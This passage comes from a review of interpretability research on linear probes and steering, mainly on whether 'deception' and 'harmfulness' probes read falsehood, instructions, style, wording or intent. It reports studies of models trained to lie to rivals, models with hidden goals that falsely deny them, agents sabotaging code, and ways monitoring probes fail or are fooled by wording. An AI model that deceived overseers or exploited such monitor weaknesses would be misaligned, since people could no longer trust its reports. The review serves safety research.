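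The side effects don't seem to come from features interfering with each other. When Mueller and colleagues steered with two features at once, the result was almost exactly the sum of their separate effects, with an *R²* of at least 0.98. For example, if one feature raised positive sentiment by 2 and an unrelated one raised it by 1, steering with both would raise it by about 3. Two features can act independently and still both affect the same concept, so evidence that two concepts occupy separate subspaces is not enough to show that one can be changed without affecting the other.

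These experiments used simple artificial sentences and measured the effects with a probe rather than by having someone read the model's text. The choice of feature may also explain part of the result. Mueller and colleagues cite earlier evidence that the features that best detect a concept in the input are almost never the ones that best control it in the output.

The probe that best detects a behavior may not give the best direction for steering it. In *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026), logistic regression gave the best detector for deception and for high-stakes situations on new kinds of text, but the difference between class averages gave the better steering direction. The best layers for steering, between 6 and 15, often differed from the best layers for detection, which were 12, 20 and 19 for the three behaviors studied.

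### When steering has no effect

A direction that predicts a concept well may have no effect when added to the activations. In *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026), a probe predicted whether an error in a model's written reasoning would carry through to later steps. Steering along the probe's direction changed the error rate no more than steering along random directions, at any strength from −10 to +10.

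When changing the encoded value has no effect, the model may still be using the information, either through another copy of it or through a nonlinear combination that one direction doesn't capture. *Lagged Coupling* (2026) adds a probe's direction at a single place in the model. It interprets the absence of an effect as evidence against the assumption that a direction good for reading a value is also good for writing it, not as proof that steering is impossible.

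When an intervention has no effect, researchers also need to check that it could have had one. In *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision* (2026), a probe could read which candidate answer a model favored during its reasoning. The researchers steered the model towards a different candidate to see whether it would mention that one next. As a check, they had decided in advance to test the same steering at the point where the model gives its answer. It changed none of 400 answers there, so they declared the main experiment uninterpretable. They then replaced the entire activation with one from another point. The model's next mention changed as intended in 70% of cases, compared with 9% when the replacement came from a random point in the same reasoning. The whole activation therefore influences what comes next, but it contains much more than what the probe reads.

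A floor can also hide an effect. *The Truth Was Never Gone* reports a direction that perfectly separated true from false but had no consistent effect when added in small amounts. The model never answered truthfully in the test situation before steering, so the experiment could have detected only an increase in truthful answers.

Swapping whole activations and steering along one direction can also give different results in the same model. *Reasoning or Pattern Exploitation?* (2026) studied a model trained to play a board game between X and O. Inserting an activation from a different board at layer 25 of 28 raised the share of moves that suited that board from 10% to 66%. Steering along the direction that separates "X to move" from "O to move" did not by itself determine the move. Late activations carry enough information to determine the move, but whose turn it is seems to be only a small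 part of that information.

When an intervention has an effect, it has to be compared with a control that changes the activations by the same amount. *What Would Falsify It?* (2026) found that a control can change them by a different amount even when it applies the same operation at the same location. After the researchers corrected for this, the choice of input from which the inserted activation was taken no longer made a detectable difference.

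The reverse also happens, where steering works but reading fails. *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures* (2026) cites experiments with function vectors, which are directions that make a model carry out a task such as giving the opposite of a word. In 5 of 72 combinations of task and model, these vectors steered the output although three decoders failed to read the answer from the activations. *Steerable but Not Decodable* suggests that such vectors encode instructions for a computation rather than its answer. If so, a probe for the answer could fail even when the vector has a large effect on the output.

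### Necessity and sufficiency

Erasure tests whether a piece of information is necessary for a behavior, and steering or swapping tests whether changing that information is enough to change the behavior. The two kinds of test can give different results when a model has more than one copy of the information.

Suppose a model stores the subject's number twice and chooses a plural verb if either copy is plural. Erasing one copy in a sentence with a plural subject doesn't change the verb, so neither copy is necessary. Changing one copy to plural in a sentence with a singular subject does change the verb, so either copy is sufficient. If the model instead requires both copies to be plural, erasing one copy in the plural sentence changes the verb, but making one copy plural in the singular sentence doesn't. Each copy is then necessary but not sufficient.

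The direction of the change matters for the same reason. Under the first rule, changing one copy from singular to plural changes the verb, but changing one copy from plural to singular does not. Researchers who only changed "boy" to "boys" would conclude that the copy fully controls the verb, while those who only changed "boys" to "boy" would conclude that it has no effect. Running both experiments and also erasing the property can distinguish these cases.

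Neither kind of test measures how much the information contributes when nobody intervenes. To measure that, researchers should use a new value that the model produces on real inputs, and check that the amount of natural variation in the direction predicts the amount of natural variation in behavior. Sofroniew and colleagues provide evidence of this kind, since they found that ordinary readings of emotions correlate with the effects of steering with them. Steering at a strength that ordinary text never reaches does not provide such evidence, even if the effect is dramatic.

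## What the evidence on deception supports

A language model plays a car dealer. Its instructions mention that a car has been in a crash, but it tells a customer that the car hasn't. If a deception probe gives this answer a high score, there are several possible reasons. The answer is false, and it contradicts information that the model has. It may follow an instruction to deceive, and it may sound like sales talk. The model may have been unusually uncertain about what to write, or it may have intended to mislead the customer. These properties tend to occur together, so a good score on such examples doesn't reveal which of them the probe's direction tracks. Other cases help to separate them:

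| What the direction could track | A case that helps to isolate it |
|---|---|
| Falsehood | An honest mistake |
| A knowing falsehood, which contradicts the model's own information | An answer in a game of "wrong answers only" |
| An instruction to deceive | A truthful answer from a model that ignores the instruction |
| A role or style | An honest dealer with the same sales talk |
| Uncertainty | An honest guess |
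| Intent to mislead | "The last owner never mentioned a crash", if this is true |

In *Probing the Limits of the Lie Detector Approach to LLM Deception*, Berger (2026) questions the common practice of using truth probes to detect deception. Even a perfect truth probe would miss the misleading answer about the last owner, because that answer is true.

### An early comparison with lying

By 2023, several researchers had noticed that a probe could sometimes correctly classify a statement as false when the model's output labeled it true. Some compared this to lying. *Cognitive Dissonance* (Liu, Casper et al., 2023) examined such disagreements in two older models, GPT2-XL and GPT-J. In one example, the model answers "yes" when asked whether the singer Sting is a police officer, while the probe's output favors "no".

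Liu and colleagues used the word "deception", in quotation marks, only for cases where the probe was confidently right and the model confidently wrong. These cases were common in only one of three datasets, and the probe also made many mistakes on that dataset. GPT-J answered correctly 50.4% of the time on it, about the same as guessing, so a poor prompt is a simpler explanation than lying. In most other disagreements, either the probe or the model was uncertain.

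The answers also contained information that the probe lacked. On science questions, GPT-J was right 84.1% of the time and the probe 88.6%, but a weighted average of the two was right 90.5%. We wouldn't expect this if the model had all the information the probe found and simply misreported it.

### Probes trained on instructions to deceive

Later researchers trained probes on deception itself. The best-known are from *Detecting Strategic Deception with Linear Probes* (2025), in which Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues trained two probes on Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, each with a different set of examples.

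*One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (Natarajan, Jain and colleagues, 2026) describes the first set, Instructed-Pairs. The model receives a factual statement, such as one about blue whales, after a prompt to pretend to be an honest person, and the same statement after a prompt to pretend to be a deceptive one. The probe learns to tell which prompt preceded the statement. It gets no activations from the last five tokens, so its input ends at "The blue whale is the", before the statement becomes true or false. In the second set, Roleplaying, the model plays characters with a reason to lie, such as an athlete who hides an injury from a coach.

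Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues tested their probes on quite different behavior, including concealing insider trading and deliberately underperforming on safety evaluations. Probes trained on contrasting instructions had AUROCs between 0.96 and 0.999. A probe that had learned only about statements of fact wouldn't do so well, so the probes must have found something these situations share.

A probe can have a high AUROC and still catch few lies at an acceptable rate of false alarms. Al Zami, Shanaz and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of Lies*, trained a similar probe on the same model and tested it on lies in which the model denies knowing the answer to a hazardous question. The AUROC was 0.936, but at a threshold that flags 1% of answers to ordinary requests, the probe caught none of the 139 lies. Most of the lies scored higher than honest answers to the same kind of question, but lower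 than the threshold.

*AgentDecept* (2026) reports that a probe for falsification had an AUROC of 0.979 on transcripts of agents that used Google's Gemini. The probe caught 56.8% of the deceptive transcripts when false alarms were limited to 2% of neutral turns, but only 18.9% when they were limited to 1%. It used activations from a different model, GLM-4.7-Flash, as that model processed the transcripts. GLM-4.7-Flash wasn't deceiving anyone, so a probe can evidently score this well by recognizing falsification in a text.

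### Honest falsehoods

Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, tested two probes from Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues on responses that shouldn't mislead anyone. In some, the model completed a sentence sarcastically or played "wrong answers only". In others, it played an actor rehearsing an excuse about a grandmother's surgery. Both probes flagged 87% to 100% of the responses in each test.

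Falsehood alone doesn't explain the results. When the model translated or paraphrased another character's lie, the probes flagged fewer than 36% of the responses. This low rate is hard to interpret, though, because the model often added honest remarks about its translation or paraphrase, and these may have lowered the score, which Gupta and colleagues averaged over the whole response.

The probes also flagged fewer than 36% of responses when the model played an alien. In the published example, the alien correctly names Russia as the largest country, so some of these responses were true. When the model played a medieval peasant, the Roleplaying probe flagged 96% of responses and the Instructed-Pairs probe flagged 4%. The two probes therefore respond to different things, although both are called deception probes and both do well on some real deception.

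Gupta and colleagues conclude that these probes detect role-play, false information or text related to deception, not the intent to deceive. They don't extend this conclusion to other probes. A false-positive rate at one threshold can't show whether real lies score even higher than sarcasm, though they might. But an operator who used that threshold would get many false alarms from jokes and fiction.

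### Instructions and intentions

Natarajan and colleagues infer instead that the same kind of probe captures intent, because the type of deception in the prompt affects the probe's performance much more than the subject of the facts does. They trained 2,000 probes on Gemma 2 9B, varying the pair of prompts, the facts, the layer and the choice of tokens. The pair of prompts explained 70.6% of the variance in AUROC, the layer 2.7%, the facts 2.5% and the tokens 0.6%. On Llama 3.3 70B, the prompts explained 71.0%.

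This inference is too strong. Every fact appears with both prompts, so only the prompts can help a probe separate the two classes. A probe that detected only the prompt's wording would also depend far more on the prompts than on the facts. The model also doesn't write the statements in the training data, so it need not intend anything by them.

The layer's share is small partly because they tried only layers 20 to 31 in Gemma. In Llama 3.3 70B, Al Zami and colleagues' probe ranked false denials with an AUROC of 0.109 at layer 20 and 0.936 at layer 40.

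Natarajan and colleagues also looked for a prompt that would work everywhere. Across ten datasets, the probe with the usual prompts had an average AUROC of 0.689, and the best single replacement raised this by 0.032. Choosing the best probe for each dataset, from 16 with prompts about particular kinds of deception, raised it by 0.108. This choice improved the score by 0.001 on a game in which the model had to lie convincingly, and by 0.323 on lies told under pressure, where the usual probe had scored 0.374.

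0.108 is an upper limit, because the researchers chose each probe after seeing its results, and some of the 16 would beat the usual probe by luck. But when they chose a probe using half of a dataset, it also came first on the other half 45% of the time, compared with 6% by chance. They also built 16 artificial datasets, each with one kind of deception. In eight of them, the matching probe was among the best three, compared with about three datasets by chance, so matching helps, though not reliably.

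If these probes detected only an instruction to deceive, they should fail when nobody gives one. Luikham (2026), in *Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception*, compared instructed deception in Llama 3.1 70B with uninstructed deception, where the model had only an incentive to deceive. The best probe trained on instructed deception still had an AUROC of 0.918 on uninstructed deception, and a probe trained on uninstructed deception reached 0.999 on instructed deception.

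The directions for instructed and uninstructed deception had a cosine of 0.52 for fabrications and 0.44 for omissions, or angles of about 59 and 64 degrees, so they overlap only partly. The overlap doesn't extend to what distinguishes one kind of deception from another. A probe trained to tell instructed fabrications, omissions and honest answers apart recognized only 16% of uninstructed fabrications and 39% of uninstructed omissions.

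Luikham also steered the model. On prompts that gave it a reason to fabricate, steering with a direction derived from instructed fabrication raised the average fabrication score from 6 to 85 out of 100, as judged by another language model. This shows that the direction can produce deception, but it may do so by having the same effect as an instruction. The best steering directions came from the last token of the prompt, where a probe barely predicted uninstructed deception (AUROC 0.604).

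### Style, size and uncertainty

*Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs* (2026) studies Gemma 3 models with 1 to 27 billion parameters. Probes had an AUROC of at least 0.998 on clean data but failed badly when the style of the text changed. Training them on several styles raised the average AUROC to about 0.98 on styles they hadn't seen. The activations must therefore have distinguished deceptive from honest text even when the first probes failed, and those probes had relied on features of one style. Probes on larger models had seemed less robust, but this pattern disappeared with the more varied training, which worked about equally well at 4 and 27 billion parameters.

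The results are evidence against a single deception direction in these models. One-dimensional probes reached an AUROC of only 0.61 to 0.80, while probes with five or more dimensions recovered the signal. But no deception subspace passed a significance test against shuffled labels, so the signal seems to consist of many weak features.

*Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection* similarly reports that the directions a probe weights most heavily seem to encode surface features of its training source, while those that work on other data seem to encode the contrast between honesty and deception more abstractly. When the researchers used a language model to select the more abstract directions, they closed 78% of the gap to the best possible selection on reports about insider trading, but only 25% on deliberate underperformance.

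*Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs* also tests whether the probes merely detect uncertainty, measured by entropy. Entropy is 0 if a model gives one next token a probability of 100%, and 1 bit if it gives two tokens 50% each. The correlation between entropy and the probe's score was never stronger than 0.454, and removing the part of the signal that entropy could predict changed the AUROC by at most 0.004. This is good evidence against entropy as the explanation. But a model can be uncertain about a fact and still be certain of its next word, so the test doesn't cover every kind of uncertainty.

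### Lies and honest denials in the same words

Al Zami and colleagues built directions without any labeled lies. They had models play deceptive and honest characters, then subtracted the average activations for the honest characters from the average for the deceptive ones. On Llama 3.3 70B, their best direction had an average AUROC of 0.916 across several kinds of lie, compared with 0.732 for probes trained on one kind and tested on the others.

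The deceptive characters may not have been essential. The researchers also built a direction from flattering characters and their opposites, none of whom were meant to be deceptive. Excluding denials of hazardous knowledge, this direction scored 0.936, slightly better than the 0.917 for the direction built from deceptive characters. Both directions may therefore detect a manner of speaking that liars and flatterers share.

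A direction from characters who pretend not to know things flagged 88% of the lies, but also 95% of the honest denials of knowledge. It flagged none of the honest answers that claimed knowledge. A further comparison used only the 78 lies and 112 honest denials that read exactly "I do not know the answer." The three main character-based directions had AUROCs of 0.71 to 0.72, within the range of random directions, which reached 0.733. Random directions can do this well because the lies and the honest denials were replies to different questions.

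Al Zami and colleagues also built a direction for knowledge. They used 60 questions that the model could answer and 60 that nobody could, such as unrecorded details of real places, and followed each with the same denial. Because the reply never changed, its wording couldn't distinguish the two groups. The table gives the AUROC for separating lies from honest denials in the same words. Random directions exceeded the figure in the last column only 2.5% of the time.

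| Model | Knowledge direction | Upper limit for random directions |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.793 | 0.733 |
| Mistral Small 3.1 | 0.840 | 0.755 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 0.602 | 0.584 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.585 | 0.622 |

The direction helps clearly on two models and barely on Qwen. The Gemma result involves only 34 lies, and the replies compared share an opening sentence but aren't fully identical. Even where the direction works, it doesn't represent deception, since a model that knows the capital of France would presumably score high whether it gives the answer or denies knowing it. A high score indicates a lie only when the model also denies knowing the answer, so a monitor may be able to detect a lie by combining the score with the denial, without finding any internal state of deceiving.

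### When the truth and the expected answer coincide

A truth probe can score below chance on a deceptive model. The model may have hidden the truth or stopped representing it, or the cause may be what *The Truth Was Never Gone* calls perfect aliasing. The paper's main experiment is a game in which the prompt states a secret bit, 0 or 1, and the model should report that bit to an ally and the opposite to a rival.

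| Listener | Secret bit | Expected answer |
|---|---|---|
| Ally | 0 | 0 |
| Ally | 1 | 1 |
| Rival | 0 | 1 |
| Rival | 1 | 0 |

For allies, the bit and the expected answer are always the same. Training a probe for the truth on these examples is the same as training one for the expected answer, so we can't tell from them which of the two the probe has learned. For rivals, the two labels are opposites. If the probe ranks a pair of examples correctly by truth, it ranks that pair wrongly by expected answer, so its two AUROCs add up to 1.

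The experimenter trained Gemma 2 9B with rewards until it lied to rivals in every test. A probe trained only on examples with allies then had an AUROC of 0.006 for the truth with rivals, which is equivalent to 0.994 for the expected answer. A probe trained on examples with both kinds of listener scored 1.000 for the truth on the same activations, which shows that the truth was still decodable. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of separating the labels, because the second probe was trained on more examples, including labeled ones with rivals.

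Perfect aliasing doesn't always make a probe fail. Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B learned to give rivals the same answer regardless of the bit, and there the probes trained on allies scored 0.815 and 0.969 for the truth. In another test, two probes were perfect with allies, but with rivals they scored 0.080 and 0.986 on the same examples. Good results on honest examples therefore aren't enough to predict how a probe will perform on lies.

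The bit appears in the prompt, so a probe may read a copy of it instead of anything like a belief. In a harder version, Gemma had to work out the bit by comparing two quantities. A probe trained on both listeners was at chance up to layer 16 and reached 1.000 at a later layer, which suggests it read the result of a computation. However, none of the models lied reliably in this version. Steering with the probe's direction also had almost no effect on the original Gemma model, so there is little sign that the model used that direction.

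It can also be hard to tell whether a probe trained on instructions detects the instruction to deceive or the lie itself. Suppose honest and deceptive instructions are equally common, and the model lies in a fraction *a* of cases when told to be honest and *b* when told to deceive. The labels "told to deceive" and "lied" then agree in a fraction ½[(1 − *a*) + *b*] of cases. If the model always obeys (*a* = 0, *b* = 1), the labels are identical, so the data can't distinguish a probe for one from a probe for the other. If the model never lies when told to be honest but lies only 60% of the time when told to deceive, the labels agree in 80% of cases, and the other 20% can separate the two probes.

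In the game, the experimenter compared lies with truthful answers given under the same deceptive instruction. Probes trained on instructions ranked lies against truthful answers with an AUROC of 0.607 for one wording and 0.080 for another. These probes evidently detected the instruction much better than whether the model obeyed it.

### Deception that the text doesn't reveal

The evidence for a more optimistic view comes from *Telling FIBS*, by Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026). They trained linear and more complex probes on up to 152,980 transcripts covering many kinds of falsehood. They aimed to detect knowing falsehoods and explicitly excluded intent and misleading truths. In most tests, they added a question such as "Did you respond truthfully?" and compared the probe's scores for the replies "Yes" and "No".

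| What the probes had to detect | AUROC |
|---|---|
| False denials of a hidden goal, in eight specially trained models | 0.90 to 0.997 for five models, 0.81 and 0.83 for two, 0.63 for one |
| False answers about politically sensitive topics, in models from China | At least 0.98, except for the smallest model |
| Sabotage by coding agents, on two benchmarks | 0.987 and 0.980 for the best probes |

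On the sabotage benchmarks, the best text monitors that saw only the agents' actions were close behind, at 0.977 and 0.976. The difference was larger at a 1% false-positive rate, where the best probe for the largest Qwen model caught 25 to 28 percentage points more of the sabotage steps than a monitor using the language model Kimi K3.

The hidden goals are a harder test of meaning, because the same denial can be a lie from one model and true from another. One model had learned to recommend a fictional company, Bird Labs, to enterprise customers and to deny doing so. The probe distinguished its false denials from honest ones with an AUROC of 0.997, and caught 94% of the false denials with 2% false positives.

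Zolfaghari's experiments raise the possibility that such a probe only detects a trace of the extra training. In a further test, the prompt described the user as a free-tier customer, and the same model behaved like the original model and did not promote Bird Labs. The probe's AUROC on its denials of the goal was then only 0.75, and the probe flagged 2% of them. The weights were the same in both cases, so a trace of training can't be the whole explanation. The probe might still respond to the mention of an enterprise customer, which the model had learned to associate with lying.

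The probes weren't generally better than asking the model. Hollinsworth and colleagues measured how likely the model was to admit a falsehood in reply to the added question. Across the eight models, this likelihood had a median AUROC of 0.913, compared with 0.908 for one of the most complex probes. The information that a denial was false therefore also affected the models' output probabilities, so detecting it didn't require reading the activations.

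Hollinsworth and colleagues suggest that the model on which the probe scored 0.63 may not have believed it had the hidden goal. The AUROC rose to 0.93 when the conversation included an example of the hidden behavior, which fits their suggestion. But if researchers explain every miss this way, the claim that probes detect knowing falsehoods cannot be refuted. Tests of belief therefore have to be independent of the probe, as Herrmann and Levinstein's criteria are.

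### Whether intent could have a direction

Some AI safety researchers doubt that looking for a direction is the right way to find intent. They argue that a strategic deceiver has a goal, beliefs about what its listener thinks, and expectations about how the listener will react. It would behave differently if the listener already knew the truth. A model that has learned to tell everyone that the sky is green is not a strategic deceiver, even if it represents the sky as blue.

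Goals and beliefs describe what a system is doing as an agent, while directions and layers describe how it computes. Sometimes the two kinds of description match in a simple way. Refusing a request, for example, seems to correspond fairly well to one direction. But an intention to mislead might consist of several simpler states, or the model might implement it differently in different situations.

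Deception might also have no separate counterpart inside the model. A chess program that searches through possible moves can identify the better of two moves, although this information lies in the search as a whole and not in any one variable. The philosopher Gilbert Ryle made a similar point about a visitor who has seen every part of a university's campus and still asks where the university is.

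Critics accept that some of these states may have no simple counterpart inside the model, but they don't think this makes it a mistake to look for one. The refusal direction shows that some states do, and researchers can make progress on those without a general theory. The doubters largely agree, but reply that success with refusal is little reason to expect the same for every state that matters to safety.

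Another reply is that a monitor could detect knowing falsehoods without determining intent, which is roughly what Hollinsworth and colleagues do. The doubters object that a model may have a readable representation of where Paris is, but not of whether a complicated safeguard is adequate. They add that a model can deceive by saying whatever its listener wants to hear, without representing it as true or false. They concede that a probe trained on labeled examples may not need a theory of intent, though someone still has to decide which examples count as lies.

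For this reason, success at detecting falsehoods or instructions is weak evidence that intent to deceive has a direction, though it may still have one. A better test would keep the words and the facts the same and change only whether the listener could be misled. The rehearsed excuse about the grandmother comes close to this test, and the probes of Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues failed it. Hollinsworth and colleagues' probes might do better, but their experiments on hidden goals test whether a denial is true, not whether the model says it in order to mislead.

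### The strongest claim for each reading

| Reading | What the evidence supports |
|---|---|
| Falsehood | In a Gemma 2 9B model that lies to every rival, a linear probe trained on both allies and rivals can read the true bit perfectly. |
| Knowing falsehood | In five of eight models with hidden goals, probes separate false denials from honest ones with an AUROC of at least 0.90. Across all eight, they do about as well as a follow-up question to the model. |
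| Instruction to deceive | In Llama 3.1 70B, a direction for instructed deception partly overlaps with one for uninstructed deception, and the best probe transfers with an AUROC of 0.918. |
| Role or style | In Llama 3.3 70B, a direction from characters who feign ignorance mostly follows the wording of a denial. |
| Uncertainty | In Gemma 3, next-token entropy explains almost none of the deception probes' success. |
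| Intent to mislead | In Llama 3.1 70B, steering with a deception direction makes deceptive answers more common. This is compatible with intent, but equally with the effect of an instruction. |

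## What the evidence on harmfulness supports

A supposed harm direction could track the wording and format of a request, the harmfulness of what it asks for, or the model's readiness to refuse. These usually occur together in the data, because researchers take harmful and harmless requests from different collections and most models refuse the harmful ones. For example, "How can I kill a Python process?" is about closing a computer program, but it shares the word "kill" with "How can I kill a person?" If a probe for harmful requests flags both, it may be responding to that word. If the model also refuses both, the probe may be detecting that the model is about to refuse.

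### Probes that read the format of a request

Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *False Sense of Security*, trained probes on seven models to tell harmful requests from harmless ones. The probes were more than 98% accurate on held-out examples from the collections used in training, but most failed on other collections. One probe for Llama 3.1 70B, trained on ordinary instructions from Alpaca and harmful ones from ForbiddenQuestions, flagged only 0.4% of the requests in AdvBench, which contains only harmful requests. The best probe flagged 43.4%. These figures depend on the threshold for flagging a request, so the probes might still have ranked harmful requests above harmless ones.

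A classifier that only counted words and short phrases correctly classified 84% to 100% of held-out examples from the training collections, so wording was enough to tell them apart.

The next experiment tests whether the probes relied on the wording. Wang and colleagues had GPT-4o "clean" the harmful requests by replacing the harmful content with harmless content and keeping the sentence structure, so that "How to make a bomb" became "How to make a bread". For Gemma-3-4b-it, a probe trained on Alpaca and AdvBench correctly classified 99.0% of ordinary test examples but 24.4% of cleaned requests, wrongly flagging the other 75.6% as harmful. (One caption in the paper describes accuracy on the cleaned requests as high, which contradicts the figures.) GPT-4o then reworded the cleaned requests without changing their harmless meaning. The table gives the share of these harmless requests that the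 probes flagged as harmful.

| Model | Source of the requests | Cleaned | Cleaned and reworded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-4b-it | AdvBench | 75.6% | 17.3% |
| Gemma-3-4b-it | HarmBench | 75.5% | 9.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | AdvBench | 79.4% | 4.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | HarmBench | 79.0% | 2.0% |
| Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct | AdvBench | 73.6% | 0.2% |
| Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct | HarmBench | 63.5% | 0.0% |

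The probes evidently responded much more to the phrasing of these requests than to their content. The cleaning was imperfect, since GPT-4o's instructions suggested replacing "launder money" with "lauder clothes", but such odd wording is unlikely to explain differences this large.

Particular words also affected the probes. They flagged as harmful 40% to 80% of the harmless questions in XSTest, a test set that includes the question about the Python process. *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* (2026) similarly traces most of a toxicity probe's confidence to a few features in the earliest layers that respond to derogatory words.

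Wang and colleagues conclude that learning superficial patterns is "inherent to the probing paradigm", because logistic regression and a small neural network failed in the same way. But all these classifiers were trained on data in which format and harmfulness coincided, with no harmless requests in AdvBench's format to discourage them from using the format. A plot in the paper also shows harmful and cleaned requests in the same cluster, but it includes only the directions with the most variance, which may leave out harmfulness.

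They don't deny that the models understand harm. Three of the models answered correctly 96.5% to 100% of the time when asked directly whether a request was harmful. This test used the original requests, not the cleaned ones, so the models may also have relied on the wording.

### Probes trained or tested on closer matches

If the training data were the problem, probes should do better when both harmful and harmless examples contain alarming words. Tsatsos (2026), in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, trained probes on XSTest, which pairs harmless questions with harmful ones containing the same alarming words. On kinds of question left out of training, the probes for four models had AUROCs of 0.88 to 0.93, compared with 0.73 for the best text-only classifier.

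Much of this advantage disappeared on OR-Bench, a different set of harmful requests and harmless ones that sound harmful. The probes' AUROCs there were 0.67 to 0.84, compared with 0.64 for the text-only classifier, so the probes detected something beyond the words. They also responded to the appearance of harm, flagging 29% to 42% of the harmless requests that sound harmful but at most 3% of ordinary instructions.

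Maruyama and Pace used Wang and colleagues' cleaned requests to study 39 versions of OLMo 3 7B, saved at different stages of training. They built harm directions by subtracting the average activation for Alpaca instructions from the average for harmful prompts in BeaverTails. On held-out prompts from the same collections, the AUROC was high even for a network that had hardly begun training, so the score must have come largely from superficial differences. The directions were near chance at distinguishing original from cleaned requests before training, and improved as training went on.

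This is the best evidence that the directions come to track content as well as format, since the two kinds of request have the same structure. But the requests also differ in vocabulary, because "bomb" is a more alarming word than "bread", so the model may only have learned which words tend to appear in dangerous contexts.

### From a refusal direction to a harmfulness direction

Much of the research on refusal builds on *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024), in which Arditi and colleagues found a direction that, when added to a model's activations, made it refuse harmless instructions. They computed the direction from the difference between the model's activations on harmful and harmless requests. Since models refuse most harmful requests, this difference could reflect harmfulness, refusal or both.

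In *A Language Model's Guide Through Latent Space*, von Rütte, Anagnostidis and colleagues (2024) trained probes to detect whether a response was appropriate, meaning that it helped with a harmless request or refused a toxic one. Every request came with both a helpful response and a refusal, so neither the request's toxicity nor whether the response was a refusal was enough on its own to predict the label. A linear probe that only added up separate signals for these two features could get at most three of the four combinations right, or 75%. The best probes reached about 90% for Llama-2-chat and 85% for Mistral-instruct. The models' activations therefore seem to encode something about whether the response suits the request, although refusals of harmless requests may also have been worded differently from other refusals.

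Yet steering along this direction made the models comply more or less often regardless of what the user wanted, and didn't make their responses more appropriate. Of the concepts von Rütte and colleagues tested, truthfulness was the only one for which better detectors clearly tended to give better steering directions.

Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, looked for harmfulness and refusal at different tokens. A chat prompt consists of the user's request followed by a few template tokens that mark where the model's answer begins. They compared the last token of the request with the last token of the template. At each position, they separately averaged the activations for harmful requests that the model refused and for harmless requests that it accepted. They then checked which average was closer to the activations for harmful requests that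 the model accepted and for harmless requests that it refused.

| Exception | Closer to, at the end of the request | Closer to, at the end of the template |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful request that the model accepts | Refused harmful requests | Accepted harmless requests |
| Harmless request that the model refuses | Accepted harmless requests | Refused harmful requests |

The activations at the end of the request clustered by harmfulness, and those at the end of the template clustered by what the model was about to do. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that the second pattern might instead arise because the model misjudges these requests by the end of the template and acts on the mistake.

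Zhao and colleagues built a harmfulness direction from the end of the request and a refusal direction from the end of the template. In Llama 2, the cosine similarity between the two was only about 0.1. Steering with either one made models refuse harmless requests, so refusal alone couldn't distinguish them. The researchers therefore added a question about whether the request could cause harm, to be answered "Certainly" if it could and "No" if it couldn't.

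| Request | Answer without steering | After steering on harmfulness | After adding the refusal direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Make a cake | No | Certainly (direction added) | No |
| Make a bomb | Certainly | No (direction subtracted) | No |

Adding the harmfulness direction makes the model refuse an ordinary request but answer "Certainly" to this question, so the direction can't simply push the model towards words of refusal. It must affect something closer to the model's assessment of the request.

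The result for the refusal direction is harder to interpret. Zhao and colleagues infer from the cake example that adding this direction leaves the model's judgment of harm unchanged. But "No" is also a word of refusal, and adding the direction produces "No" for the bomb as well, so the direction may make that answer more likely whatever the question.

The experiment also doesn't separate harmfulness from alarming wording. If the model treats alarming words as a sign of danger, a direction that represents those words could also switch its answer to "Certainly". The harmfulness direction is computed from the difference between harmful and harmless requests, so it may partly reflect the format that misled Wang and colleagues' probes.

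### Refusal can change while the reading of harm stays

Further training can weaken a model's refusals even when the new data are harmless. In *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning*, Cao, Lyu and colleagues (2026) studied 138 models fine-tuned on ordinary data. They trained probes on the original models and applied them unchanged to the fine-tuned ones. For each probe, they divided the gap between its average scores for harmful and harmless requests by the spread of the scores, then compared the result with the same figure for the original model.

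At the end of the request, the fine-tuned models kept 97% to 113% of the original separation between harmful and harmless requests. At the end of the template, the 84 models whose refusals had weakened by at least 10 percentage points kept a median of 38%, while the others kept 87%. Models that had begun to answer more of the harmful requests kept less separation at the template (rank correlation −0.87). Within a model, the harmful requests it answered had also moved further towards the harmless ones than the harmful requests it refused.

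Cao and colleagues tested several ways that wording might explain the result. Matching harmful and harmless requests by word count did not change it. The original models' probes were weaker on requests from new collections, with AUROCs of 0.83 to 0.96, so part of their near-perfect performance came from the choice of collections. Probes at the end of the template flagged 47% to 83% of harmless requests that sound harmful, while probes at the end of the request flagged only 1% to 6%. But the probes at the end of the request also caught only 27% to 51% of harmful requests from new collections, compared with 97% to 99% at the end of the template, so their low rate of false alarms was partly due to a strict threshold.

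These results support the distinction between harmfulness and refusal across many more models than Zhao and colleagues tested. They are observational, though, and Cao and colleagues make no causal claim about either position.

How separate harmfulness and refusal are also depends on the layer and the model. *HARC* (2026) reports that in Llama 3.1 8B, the directions for the two are tightly coupled in the middle layers and most distinct in the late ones. *Decided Upstream, Written Late* (2026) finds that in a multilingual model, the change in activations that accompanies refusal is nearly at right angles to the harm direction in every layer. Harm could be read from a signal shared across several languages, so the probe wasn't just detecting particular English words.

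Separate directions can still influence each other. *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (2026) describes swapping parts of the activations between 42 pairs of matched requests in an OLMo model. Swapping parts that covered more moral concepts had a larger effect on the model's moral judgments, but the effect on refusal was no larger than from swapping the single direction for harm. Refusal in this model therefore seems to depend on harm more than on other moral content. In a Llama model, however, refusal responded to moral content more broadly.

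Vocabulary can also affect refusal. Zhang, Zandsalimy and Sushmita (2026), in *Which Words a Model Fears*, found that adding a single word to a harmless prompt could make a model refuse it, whether or not the word mattered to the request. So a probe that responds to alarming words may be detecting something the model also uses, even if "harmfulness" is the wrong name for it.

### How harm-related concepts are arranged

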